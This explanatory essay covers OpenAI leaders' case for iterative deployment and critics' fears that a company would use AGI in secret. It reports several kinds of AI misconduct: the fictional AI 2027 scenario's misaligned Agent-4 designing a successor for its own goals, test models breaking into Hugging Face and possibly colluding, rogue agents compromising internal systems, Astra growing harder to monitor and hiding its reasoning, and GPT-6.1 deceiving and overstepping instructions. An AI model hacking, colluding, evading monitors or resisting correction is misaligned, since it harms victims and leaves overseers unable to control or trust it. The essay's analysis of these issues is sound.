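# OpenAI's leaders on releasing AGI gradually or holding it back

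## What have OpenAI's leaders said about releasing AGI gradually, and why?

OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded it in late 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, benefits all of humanity. Altman is now the chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, who led the pretraining of GPT-4, the company's main model of 2023, is the chief scientist. Since 2023 OpenAI's leaders have argued that the safest way to reach AGI is to release increasingly strong systems and learn from the use of each before releasing the next. They call this iterative deployment. Some former employees, most prominently Daniel Kokotajlo, expect instead that the company will first use its strongest systems internally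 and that the public will hear of them late.

TIME noted in January 2025 that OpenAI has historically defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." Its leaders have also used looser definitions. In 2023 the company wrote of AI systems "generally smarter than humans", and in February 2025 Altman called AGI a weakly defined term and used it to mean a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. OpenAI's contract with its largest backer, Microsoft, reportedly also defined AGI financially, as a system capable of generating about $100 billion in profit. A system could meet these definitions at very different times.

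Most of what OpenAI's leaders have written about gradualism concerns releasing systems, which means letting people outside the company use them, whether everyone or a few approved customers. They have written much less about disclosing systems, which means telling outsiders that they exist and what they can do. OpenAI disclosed a model without fully releasing it in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2, let some news outlets try a demo, and withheld the full version.

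### The argument of 2023

Altman made the case for releasing AGI gradually in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, three months after it launched ChatGPT. He assumed that AGI would bring serious risks of misuse, accidents and social disruption, but that its benefits were so great that society neither could nor should stop its development forever. He therefore considered how AGI should arrive, and argued that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one."

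He favored gradual release partly because, he wrote, plans that look right in theory often turn out strangely in practice, and most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far. A developer who deploys weaker versions along the way can make mistakes while they still do little harm, and correct them, whereas one who keeps a system in the laboratory until it is finished gets only one attempt at introducing it to the world. OpenAI already had some evidence for this. It reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that people often misused its models in different ways from those its staff had feared most, and that deployment had taught it far more about misuse than research alone could have. This is good evidence that real use reveals how people abuse a model, but not strong evidence of how a far more capable system would behave.

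Altman also argued that institutions adapt slowly. If AI improves in steps that everyone can see, people and policymakers have time to understand it, try it, adapt the economy, write regulation and work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low." He added that wide access would spread power and bring in ideas from more people. That last point took up one sentence in 2023 but had become the centre of the case by 2026.

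The argument works only if the public is using something close to the company's best system, a premise Altman did not spell out. If the best released model is far behind the best internal one, society is adjusting to a much weaker system, and the eventual release of the stronger one will be sudden no matter how many smaller releases came before it.

Altman made continued release conditional. He wrote that OpenAI was becoming more cautious as its systems came closer to AGI and would act as if the risks were existential. If the balance of benefit and harm from deployment shifted, for instance by empowering malicious actors or accelerating an unsafe race, he wrote that "we would significantly change our plans around continuous deployment." Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, had read a draft of the post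 in which that sentence ended at "plans", and commented that he could not quite tell what it meant. The last three words of the published version make clearer what would change, but they leave open how bad the balance would have to get, who would judge it, and whether OpenAI would tell anyone about the judgment.

Altman also expected the final stages of the transition to go fast, even if it began slowly. He wrote that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly. If so, the steps from one release to the next would be largest when the lessons mattered most, unless developers slowed down on purpose. Altman said developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures."

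### From "increasingly cautious" to a personal AGI for everyone

In *Reflections*, a January 2025 post on his blog, Altman wrote that OpenAI was now "confident we know how to build AGI" as it had traditionally understood the term, and that it was turning its aim toward superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability. If anything, his support for gradual release had grown. In 2023 he had called it the best way to bring AGI into existence carefully. He now called it "the best way to make an AI system safe", a stronger claim because it treats release as a method of safety engineering. Around the same time he told Bloomberg, in remarks that TIME quoted, that the risks were real and that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn."

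A month later, in *Three Observations*, Altman repeated that OpenAI launches products early and often so that society and the technology have time to evolve together. He also wrote that OpenAI should lean further toward individual empowerment as AGI came closer, because the other likely path was authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations. In 2023 he had treated the approach of AGI as a reason for more caution about deployment. The two positions are compatible, since he still expected some unpopular safety limits, but his default had shifted from caution toward empowering individuals.

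OpenAI explained the theory behind the change in *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025. The company had once pictured AGI as a discontinuity, a moment when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In that view, today's systems are useful mainly for practice. OpenAI now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

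In its discussion of iterative deployment, OpenAI also described what it might do if a model's risks came to outweigh its benefits. It might test the model in secure settings, deploy it in constrained environments, limit it to trusted users, or release tools and technologies that the AI had developed "rather than the AI itself." Under the last option, the public might get a new drug or a piece of software, but the system that designed it would stay inside the company, so society could not get used to the system by using it.

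Two texts from 2026 emphasised the distribution of power. In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) said that either a handful of companies would control superintelligence or people would hold it in a decentralised way, and that the second was much better. He described preparing for AI-driven shocks as an expansion of iterative deployment. But he could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to give up some empowerment for more resilience, or work with governments and rival developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

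In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) named three goals in *Built for broad benefit*: to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy, and to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI." They wrote that the safer future is one in which many people hold power. They also wanted an international body that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary. An automated researcher is useful first to the company that builds it, and they expected AI systems to be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, alongside its human researchers. They did not say whether people outside OpenAI would get the same system, or how long after OpenAI they would get it.

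Altman was still arguing for gradual release in an August interview, saying that "society and the model will evolve together" (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026). But in late September, the company halted the rollout of a more advanced model, according to AsiaOne's *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). On November 30, Altman called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people, to be loosened as confidence in safety grows (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026). That goes further than the 2023 escape clause, which concerned only deployment.

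### Sutskever's email and the quarrel over GPT-2

In 2016, however, Sutskever, who was later OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that as they got closer to building AI "it will make sense to start being less open." He wrote that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science." Musk replied "Yup." OpenAI (2024) published the exchange to rebut a lawsuit in which Musk accused the company of abandoning its mission.

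Sutskever was responding to an essay on AI and openness by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. In the longer text of the email, which Willison (2024) quoted, Sutskever argued that if AI goes through a hard takeoff, a very rapid climb from modest to overwhelming ability, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then a laboratory that publishes everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. OpenAI's excerpt ends just before a parenthesis where he added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes."

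The email and the 2023 post conflict less than they seem to, because Sutskever was writing about sharing research and code, while Altman was writing about the use of finished systems. A company can sell access to a model and publish little about how it works. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman, now OpenAI's president, took this approach when he described the September 2026 model GPT-6 Astra but declined to discuss its architecture. The main difference between the email and the post is over how quickly AI will advance. Sutskever's case for becoming less open assumed a hard takeoff, and the case for iterative deployment works best if there isn't one.

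The same question underlies a dispute about GPT-2. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full model for fear of malicious uses, then released a partial version and, months later, the full one. Some researchers at the time called the fears overblown or suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI partly agreed with them in its March 2025 post. It attributed the decision to the old view of AGI development as discontinuous, which meant treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* preserves an earlier, harsher wording, "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power."

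Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had taken part in the GPT-2 discussions, accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He wrote that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI had put the model out in increments and shared lessons at each step. He also denied that a belief in sudden AGI had motivated the caution ("None of it"). He worried that OpenAI's post seemed to treat safety concerns as alarmist until someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, which he called "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems."

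Brundage has the stronger argument about the history. Altman conceded his main point in April 2026, when he wrote that the worry about GPT-2 was misplaced but had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. GPT-2 proved harmless, but nobody knew that in 2019, so the worry may still have been reasonable then. For AGI, the burden of proof matters more than this history. A company that releases a system unless someone proves it dangerous will act differently from one that withholds it until someone shows it is safe, though both can call their approach iterative deployment.

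### Does release speed up the race, and do the lessons carry over?

Alexander responded to the 2023 post soon after it appeared, in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He argued that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline" because OpenAI's research advanced the state of the art and drew rivals into a race. That left less time for alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend. He cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where the expected date of superintelligence had moved from 2043 to 2031 in about a year. That would leave the researchers eight years instead of twenty, though Alexander thought the forecasters had probably overreacted.

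He added that Altman's argument, taken literally, calls for a much slower pace, in which a company would release one system, wait until people had adapted and researchers had learned what they could, and only then release another. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot in February 2023, and had GPT-4 ready to follow. Brockman's account partly supports this criticism. He told Stratechery that GPT-4 had finished training by about August 2022, and that he saw the ChatGPT launch, which used an older model, as a way to test the serving infrastructure before GPT-4 came out. Altman has written that the purpose was to show people something important about the future and to make the models better and safer. Both motives may have played a part, but testing infrastructure has little to do with helping society adjust.

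The best of the replies that Alexander thought OpenAI might give concerns computing power. If researchers find the efficient methods early, progress will be limited by the size of the available computers, and giant computers are slow to build and hard to hide. An AI slightly smarter than people could not then get far ahead by finding easy improvements, because people would already have found them. Moving fast now would therefore make the final stage slower. Alexander doubted that the plan would work, since it requires companies that raced early to become careful when the stakes and profits are highest. OpenAI's own expectations have since weakened the reply further. Altman and Pachocki believe that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within a few years, which suggests that many better methods remain to be found.

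Still, Alexander's objection is mainly an argument against building AI fast. A company that stopped releasing AI but kept building it might slow its rivals a little, but it would also be doing research in secret and then releasing the results all at once. Alexander granted that OpenAI was avoiding this.

In his comments on Altman's draft, Soares criticised the idea of learning from weak systems. He expected sharp jumps in ability whatever release schedule a company chose, and wrote that repeatedly deploying weak systems would not remove the problems that developers get only one chance to solve. He suspected that the argument was a rationalisation for continuing the enjoyable work of making AI more capable. He noted that developers could learn a good deal from the systems they had by studying their inner workings. He also opposed sharing early AGI widely, because he thought it could give its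 holder a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. But he favoured developers saying openly that they were now doing their AGI research in private.

OpenAI has conceded part of this, writing in 2025 that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Its best reply is that theory alone has a poor record, and that if abilities grow in small steps, a safety method will visibly weaken before it fails. Astra offers a partial test. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. It also said that Astra still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. As Soares would expect, a safeguard had begun to weaken as the models improved, but OpenAI noticed before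 the safeguard was gone, which is what Altman would hope for. Because OpenAI noticed through its own evaluations, this supports building in small steps and testing each one, but gives no particular support to public release.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company deploys often and changes little each time. But he was unconvinced that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from one to the next.

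### No promised date, and no obvious moment

None of the texts discussed here commits OpenAI to announcing AGI by a set time or within a set period after building it. The 2023 post comes closest. In it, Altman wrote that "it's important to share information about progress with the public" and that there should be public consultation on major decisions. He also thought that independent audits should precede releases and that major governments should have insight into very large training runs. In a note added after publication, Soares asked what concrete action the line about sharing information was supposed to require, and the post names none. The 2025 safety post lists many things that OpenAI shares, including safety research and the results of tests on its models, but it includes no duty to reveal an unreleased model. In April 2026, Altman promised to be "transparent about when, how, and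 why our operating principles change", but OpenAI could keep that promise without disclosing its best model.

The continuous view of AGI makes a firmer promise hard to write. Suppose that over one year a series of systems goes from outperforming people at 45 percent of economically valuable work to outperforming them at 55 percent. Along the way, a system satisfies OpenAI's definition of AGI, but nobody sees it happen, and the date depends on which jobs are counted and how performance is measured. When OpenAI drew up a scale of progress in July 2024, Goldman (2024) asked in the headline of *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* where AGI was on it. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI recalled that another famous milestone had already passed this way. The popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine passes for a human in conversation, went "whooshing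 by" while daily life continued much as before.

Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI's founders had expected a point in time that everyone would agree was AGI, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all." On the day OpenAI began releasing Astra, he said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, Axios reported, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He was giving his own opinion about a model OpenAI was releasing, so his statement doesn't show how soon the company would disclose a system it meant to hold back.

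OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once gave it a legal reason to declare that it had achieved AGI. According to TIME, Microsoft would then lose access to OpenAI's models, and the declaration was left to the "reasonable discretion" of OpenAI's board. OpenAI could, however, have told Microsoft without telling the public. By September 2026, Brockman's interviewer at Stratechery believed that the agreement no longer included the AGI definition. If he is right, OpenAI could use a system for months without disclosing it, even if its own president would call it AGI. That would fit poorly with the 2023 statement about sharing progress, but OpenAI has never set a deadline for disclosure.

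## Why do Kokotajlo and other former staff doubt that the public would be told promptly?

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher whose job included forecasting the future of AI. He quit in April 2024. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said he left because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly and wanted to speak more freely about the industry. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit.

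TIME reported that Kokotajlo risked about $2 million of equity by refusing to sign a promise not to disparage OpenAI. According to a Vox report that Willison quoted, the company's exit agreement barred former employees from criticising it for the rest of their lives and from even admitting that the agreement existed. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take equity from people who refused to sign. Such agreements matter for disclosure because outsiders depend heavily on employees for news of unreleased models.

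### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo made his case in April 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI he means an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, skill and job. This definition is stricter than OpenAI's, so Brockman's remark that OpenAI has reached AGI does not refute Kokotajlo's prediction. A company could announce that it had met OpenAI's definition and later meet Kokotajlo's without telling anyone.

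Kokotajlo expects that, unless something changes, a company that builds AGI will hide it for some months. Only its leaders, its security staff and a few isolated teams would know what its newest systems could do. The leaders would fear provoking a public backlash and spurring rivals to race harder to catch up. Privately, they might also worry about being shut down. He compares them to the leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, who hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding.

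AI companies would also find secrecy easier than earlier technology companies did. Google employees helped expose Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Kokotajlo expects AI companies to tighten their security, and an AGI project would need fewer people because AI would do much of the research. But he allows that a company could hardly hide AGI if training it required learning continuously from millions of customers.

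Kokotajlo guesses that companies typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. He cites no data, but GPT-4 fits his guess, since OpenAI announced it in March 2023, about seven months after it finished training. Companies spend some of that time testing and improving the model, so a gap doesn't necessarily mean they want to deceive anyone. More contentiously, he predicts that leaders would wait longer to announce AGI while using it to build still stronger systems.

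Kokotajlo does not expect company leaders to hide the project from everyone. He argues that even executives determined to take power would tell the White House, because a president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who already knew would regard the whistleblower as a traitor. A company could therefore brief the government early and still leave the public and most of Congress uninformed.

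Kokotajlo thinks such secrecy would make people more likely to lose control of AI. Training can leave an AI system misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers did not intend. Some misaligned systems would let people find and fix the fault, but others would try to stop them. Once systems are more capable than their makers and have wide access to the company's computers, he argues, even one that resists correction could be catastrophic. In a secret project, only a few dozen people would be looking for such failures, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. He thinks the most likely outcome is a misaligned superhuman system that this group believes is safe.

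Few people at OpenAI were already doing such work. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left by August of that year. Staff may also understand less than their numbers suggest. In his Senate testimony, Kokotajlo quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that engineers were rapidly coming to depend on the models "even to perceive the world" and that he barely looked at raw code any more. Selsam was not writing about disclosure, but his remark supports Kokotajlo's view that outside scrutiny would find things that a company's own staff miss.

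Kokotajlo also worries that even if the AI does what its makers want, the same few people would hold unprecedented power. They could use AGI to take over the government or, less drastically, ask it how to avoid a trial for their earlier reckless decisions. This is a stronger argument for telling the public than the one about control, because a few hundred outside experts sworn to secrecy could look for misalignment but could do little to stop the company's leaders from abusing their power.

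### What he wants companies to disclose

Kokotajlo asks chief executives to say publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and to promise not to do it. He also wants commitments and regulations that would make the promise hard to break unnoticed. Once its models reached a set score on certain benchmarks, a company would publish its best internal results on every important capability. It would publish and keep updating a safety case, a document arguing that its systems do not endanger the public. Employees could criticise the safety case on social media without asking permission. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get closely monitored access to every model the company was still using internally.

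Most of these measures are forms of disclosure. The last is a limited release, since people outside the company would use the models. He does not propose publishing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because terrorists could then run the models. He is less confident about these policies than about the dangers.

His demands have since grown. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan from July 2026, would make all AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040, while dozens of companies caught up with the leaders. In September, Kokotajlo told senators that OpenAI had had several incidents with rogue groups of AI agents, one of which had seriously compromised its internal infrastructure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had been able to investigate only one of the incidents, and had spent only six days on site. If he is right, outsiders may hear of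 an incident and still learn little about how serious the wider problem is.

### *AI 2027* as a worked example

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how such secrecy might come about. Alexander is the blogger who criticised Altman's 2023 post. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the race to AGI, and its models, Agent-0 to Agent-5.

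| Date in the scenario | Best system inside OpenBrain | Best OpenBrain system the public can use | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-1, especially good at AI research | Agent-0 | Little about Agent-1 |
| Early 2026 | Improving versions of Agent-1 | Agent-1 | OpenBrain releases it after rivals match Agent-0 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Agent-1 | Nothing of Agent-2's full abilities, which about 200 staff, 50 officials and some Chinese spies know |
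| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman programmer | Agent-1 | Very little, though the president soon sees an early version |
| July 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-3-mini, cheaper and weaker | OpenBrain announces AGI after rivals release models approaching the one it had in January |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | Agent-3-mini | Nothing about Agent-4 |
| October 2027 | Agent-4 | Agent-3-mini | A whistleblower leaks a memo to the New York Times |

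OpenBrain says it isn't releasing Agent-2 because the model is dangerous, but it also wants to concentrate on its own research. It had promised to share models with the British government's AI safety institute before deploying them, but it counted only external use as deployment, so the British learn nothing about the models it uses internally. In principle, a real company could also keep every pre-release commitment without telling outsiders anything, as long as it didn't release a model.

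In July, OpenBrain announces AGI and releases a version of Agent-3 to the public but keeps the full model to itself. By September it has Agent-4, but the public learns of it only about a month later, from the leaked memo, which warns that the system appears to be misaligned. In one ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs a successor to serve Agent-4's own goals. The public gets access to that successor only in 2028, when people have largely lost control. In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, partly because of public pressure after the leak.

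OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 secret for less time than the three to nine months Kokotajlo considers typical today. But by September, its AI systems are making a year's worth of algorithmic progress (improvements in the methods used to build AI) every week, so a month of secrecy covers about four years of progress at the old rate. If AI speeds up research anything like this much, the public would fall much further behind even if companies disclosed their models as promptly as they do today.

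*AI 2027* is a scenario and cannot show that a real company would behave like OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and his colleagues called it their best guess. They later added that 2027 had been the single most likely year for AGI in their forecasts, and that their median was somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median was 2029 by September 2025, when Rodriguez interviewed him in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*.

The team has since moved its forecasts earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI would probably be able to replace an AI company's entire human research staff sometime in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Such a system would roughly meet Kokotajlo's definition of AGI. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic,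 one of OpenAI's main rivals, was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. They estimated that this put the real speed-up from AI five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replied that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research and does not show that an automated researcher would soon lead to AI that masters everything else. Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration driven by AI improving AI, will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Slower progress would give governments more time to require disclosure, and a company that delayed an announcement by a few months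 would be hiding less progress, but companies would still have reasons for secrecy.

### What other insiders have said about disclosure

In June 2024, thirteen people signed an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, and six of those eleven stayed anonymous. The other two had worked at Google DeepMind. The signatories wrote that AI companies had substantial non-public information about what their systems could do and how risky they were, but only weak obligations to share any of it with governments and none to share it with the public. They did not think all the companies could be relied on to share it voluntarily. According to TIME's summary, they argued that the companies had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight.

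The letter called on companies not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop criticism about risks, and not to retaliate against employees who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed. It also called on them to support a culture of open criticism and to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent body.

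This is the clearest evidence that other former staff share Kokotajlo's distrust, but the signatories neither predicted that OpenAI would hide AGI nor demanded that companies announce their best systems. A company could meet all four demands without announcing anything, though it would find it harder to stop its employees from revealing its systems.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, days before he returned. On a podcast in May 2024, she said that OpenAI had not told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT, and that board members had learned of it on Twitter. She also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Altman has disputed her recollection of events.

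By Toner's account, the board learned about ChatGPT from social media. A board in that position may not know much about an unreleased model either, which is a reason to doubt that telling the board is an adequate substitute for telling the public. But her account does not show that OpenAI would conceal AGI. OpenAI had just released ChatGPT to the public, the model behind it was older than the company's best one, and management may not have thought the launch important enough to mention.

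The detailed prediction that AGI will stay secret for months comes mainly from Kokotajlo. Other well-known former staff have said less about whether the public would be told promptly. When Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune reported. His complaint was about priorities, and if anything it suggests that OpenAI was too eager to release. In 2025, Brundage criticized how much evidence of danger OpenAI would want before it held a model back.

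### Would announcements speed up the race?

Kokotajlo once opposed openness. He thought it would cause an intense race, which a company might win by neglecting safety or by using its AI aggressively to seize power. He changed his mind because he came to believe rivals would race about as hard as they could regardless of any announcements. He also expects the Chinese government to find out despite any secrecy, and points out that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. In his interview with Rodriguez, he said security staff at AI companies had told him that China had probably already penetrated the companies.

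This answers the objection about China better than the one about other American companies. One commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* pointed out that those companies probably do not spy on each other as well as the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project. Publishing internal results could show rivals which research directions work and help them raise money. If outsiders could use the models, rivals and the makers of open models, which anyone can download, could train their own systems on the models' answers. Another commenter replied that investors and people in the industry mostly know what is happening already, while the public can dismiss rumours as hype until someone credible confirms them. That commenter thought it mattered more whether a company with a bigger lead would really spend more on safety.

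A safety case or a list of dangerous capabilities would help rivals much less than access to the model would, so the objection to disclosure is weakest for the information the public most needs. A high test score could still spur rivals just by showing that something is possible.

Another commenter doubted that there would be much to hide, since everyone knew what AI still had to improve at, such as longer tasks, memory and making fewer things up. Outsiders could guess from this what a leading company was working on, but they could not tell how far it had got or whether its safety tests were any good.

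### Would the need for money, or a leak, end the secrecy?

OpenAI also has commercial reasons to announce its progress, since its products bring in revenue and impressive results help it attract investors and staff. Competition can also encourage disclosure. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain announces AGI in response to its rivals' releases, even though their models only approach what OpenBrain had six months earlier. This pressure is a good reason to doubt that a company in a tight race would stay silent for years.

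The need for revenue and investment is a weaker reason to expect prompt or full disclosure. In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain makes money from smaller and older models while keeping the best ones for research, and a real company could also brief large investors in confidence. Running a model for customers takes computing power that the company could use for its own work. Kokotajlo cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic already spend around half of their computing power on AI research and development. The more a model speeds up that research, the more a company gives up by selling access to it. A company can avoid this by selling a weaker version, but then the public sees only that version.

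Leaks are a more serious problem for his prediction. Hundreds of people work on a frontier model, many of them talk to friends at other companies, and a giant data centre is hard to hide. But a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is serving customers or running automated researchers. If AI does more of the research, fewer people need to know about it. Measures meant to stop foreign spies also make it harder for employees to talk to journalists, and the public could end up knowing less than a foreign intelligence service.

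Kokotajlo's argument doesn't depend on the secret lasting long. He expects it to last months, and in *AI 2027* it leaks after one month. A whistleblower would also have to convince people who have heard many exaggerated claims about AI. People in the scenario believe the leaked memo because it includes test results, so a real employee who had seen AGI but could not take out any evidence might have much less effect.

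## What has OpenAI released, delayed and held back?

If Altman's argument describes OpenAI's practice, the public should be using something close to the company's best model, but if Kokotajlo is right, the public should hear late about the most important models. The table lists eight systems in the order outsiders learned of them.

| System | What OpenAI held back, and for how long | Reason | When outsiders learned of it |
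|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | The whole model, for about seven months after training ended in August 2022 | Testing and safety work | Officially on release day, March 14, 2023 |
| Experimental model for the 2025 mathematics olympiad | The whole model; Altman expected "many months" | Research prototype | July 19, 2025, days after the contest |
| GPT-5.6 | Wide access, for a month at most from late June 2026 | US government request | By June 26, through the press |
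| Unnamed model in the Hugging Face incident | The whole model, for an unknown time | Still in testing | July 21, 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | The whole model until September 3, and its strongest cyber abilities for longer | Possible "critical" cyber ability | August 7 at the latest |
| Internal mathematics model | The whole model, from September 1 or earlier until at least late November | OpenAI says it is working on a responsible release | September 8 |
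| GPT-6.1 Astra | The whole model, planned for October | Deception and overstepping instructions | September 28 at the latest |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | No known delay | None | November 17 at the latest |

### GPT-4 and the olympiad model

OpenAI spent much of the seven months before GPT-4's release testing the model and training it to refuse harmful requests, with help from more than fifty outside experts. Some members of the public were already using GPT-4 without knowing it. Microsoft had opened its Bing chatbot to testers in February 2023 and had said only that it ran on a next-generation OpenAI model. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that this was the model Bing had been using.

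In July 2025 the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced on X that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. Altman added that OpenAI did not plan to release anything with that level of ability for many months, but neither he nor Wei gave danger as the reason.

The olympiad announcement came faster than the three to nine months that Kokotajlo considers typical, unless the model had existed long before it was tested. But the news was flattering, and Google DeepMind announced its own gold-medal result two days later. A company has much more reason to publicize such a result quickly than to publicize a model that is good at deceiving its testers or doing its researchers' jobs.

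### GPT-5.6 and the Hugging Face disclosure

The first delay of 2026 came at the US government's request. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026), Altman told staff on June 24 that officials wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners, and that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. The request concerned cybersecurity and came out of conversations with the White House's cyber and science policy offices. Stan described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch before it happened.

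The restriction did not last long. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by July 24 one version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was OpenAI's newest publicly available model. But Altman's argument depends on wide use, and during the preview only approved partners, whom the government had a say in choosing, could adapt to the model.

In July, OpenAI models under internal testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, without knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI acknowledged its role on July 21, saying the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. OpenAI did not name the second model but later said it was not Astra.

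Hugging Face had not identified the model, so OpenAI could have stayed silent for longer. On July 20, OpenAI had also described a separate incident involving a pre-release model, so it did not always wait for a victim to speak first. Still, the public learned about this model because of the harm it had done.

Critics thought the acknowledgment left out most of the important details. Toner, the former board member, told Forlini that OpenAI should share far more detail, and that the industry should be more open about how companies use their own AI internally. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, asked for a detailed transcript and asked whether the top-level AI agent had known what its subagents were doing. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, posted 13 points to explore, including whether the two models had colluded. The security company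 Penligent listed eight things OpenAI had not explained, such as what task it had assigned the models and what data they had reached.

OpenAI replied that it was still investigating and would publish a technical report, but set no date. On August 18 it said the report would come in the following weeks, and on September 1 it linked to its "learnings" from the incident. Outsiders knew within days that something serious had happened, but had to wait for an explanation that would let them judge whether it could happen again.

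### Astra and the "critical" level

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The policy sets out abilities that could cause severe harm and the safeguards required at two levels of ability, High and Critical. It covers biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's capacity to speed up AI research. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development because it could do damage from inside the company.

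A model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity in either of two ways:

- It can find previously unknown flaws, of every degree of severity, in many well-defended real-world critical systems, and build working attacks on them without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI sets its own safety framework and can change it. In an April 2025 revision, it stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. The revision also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

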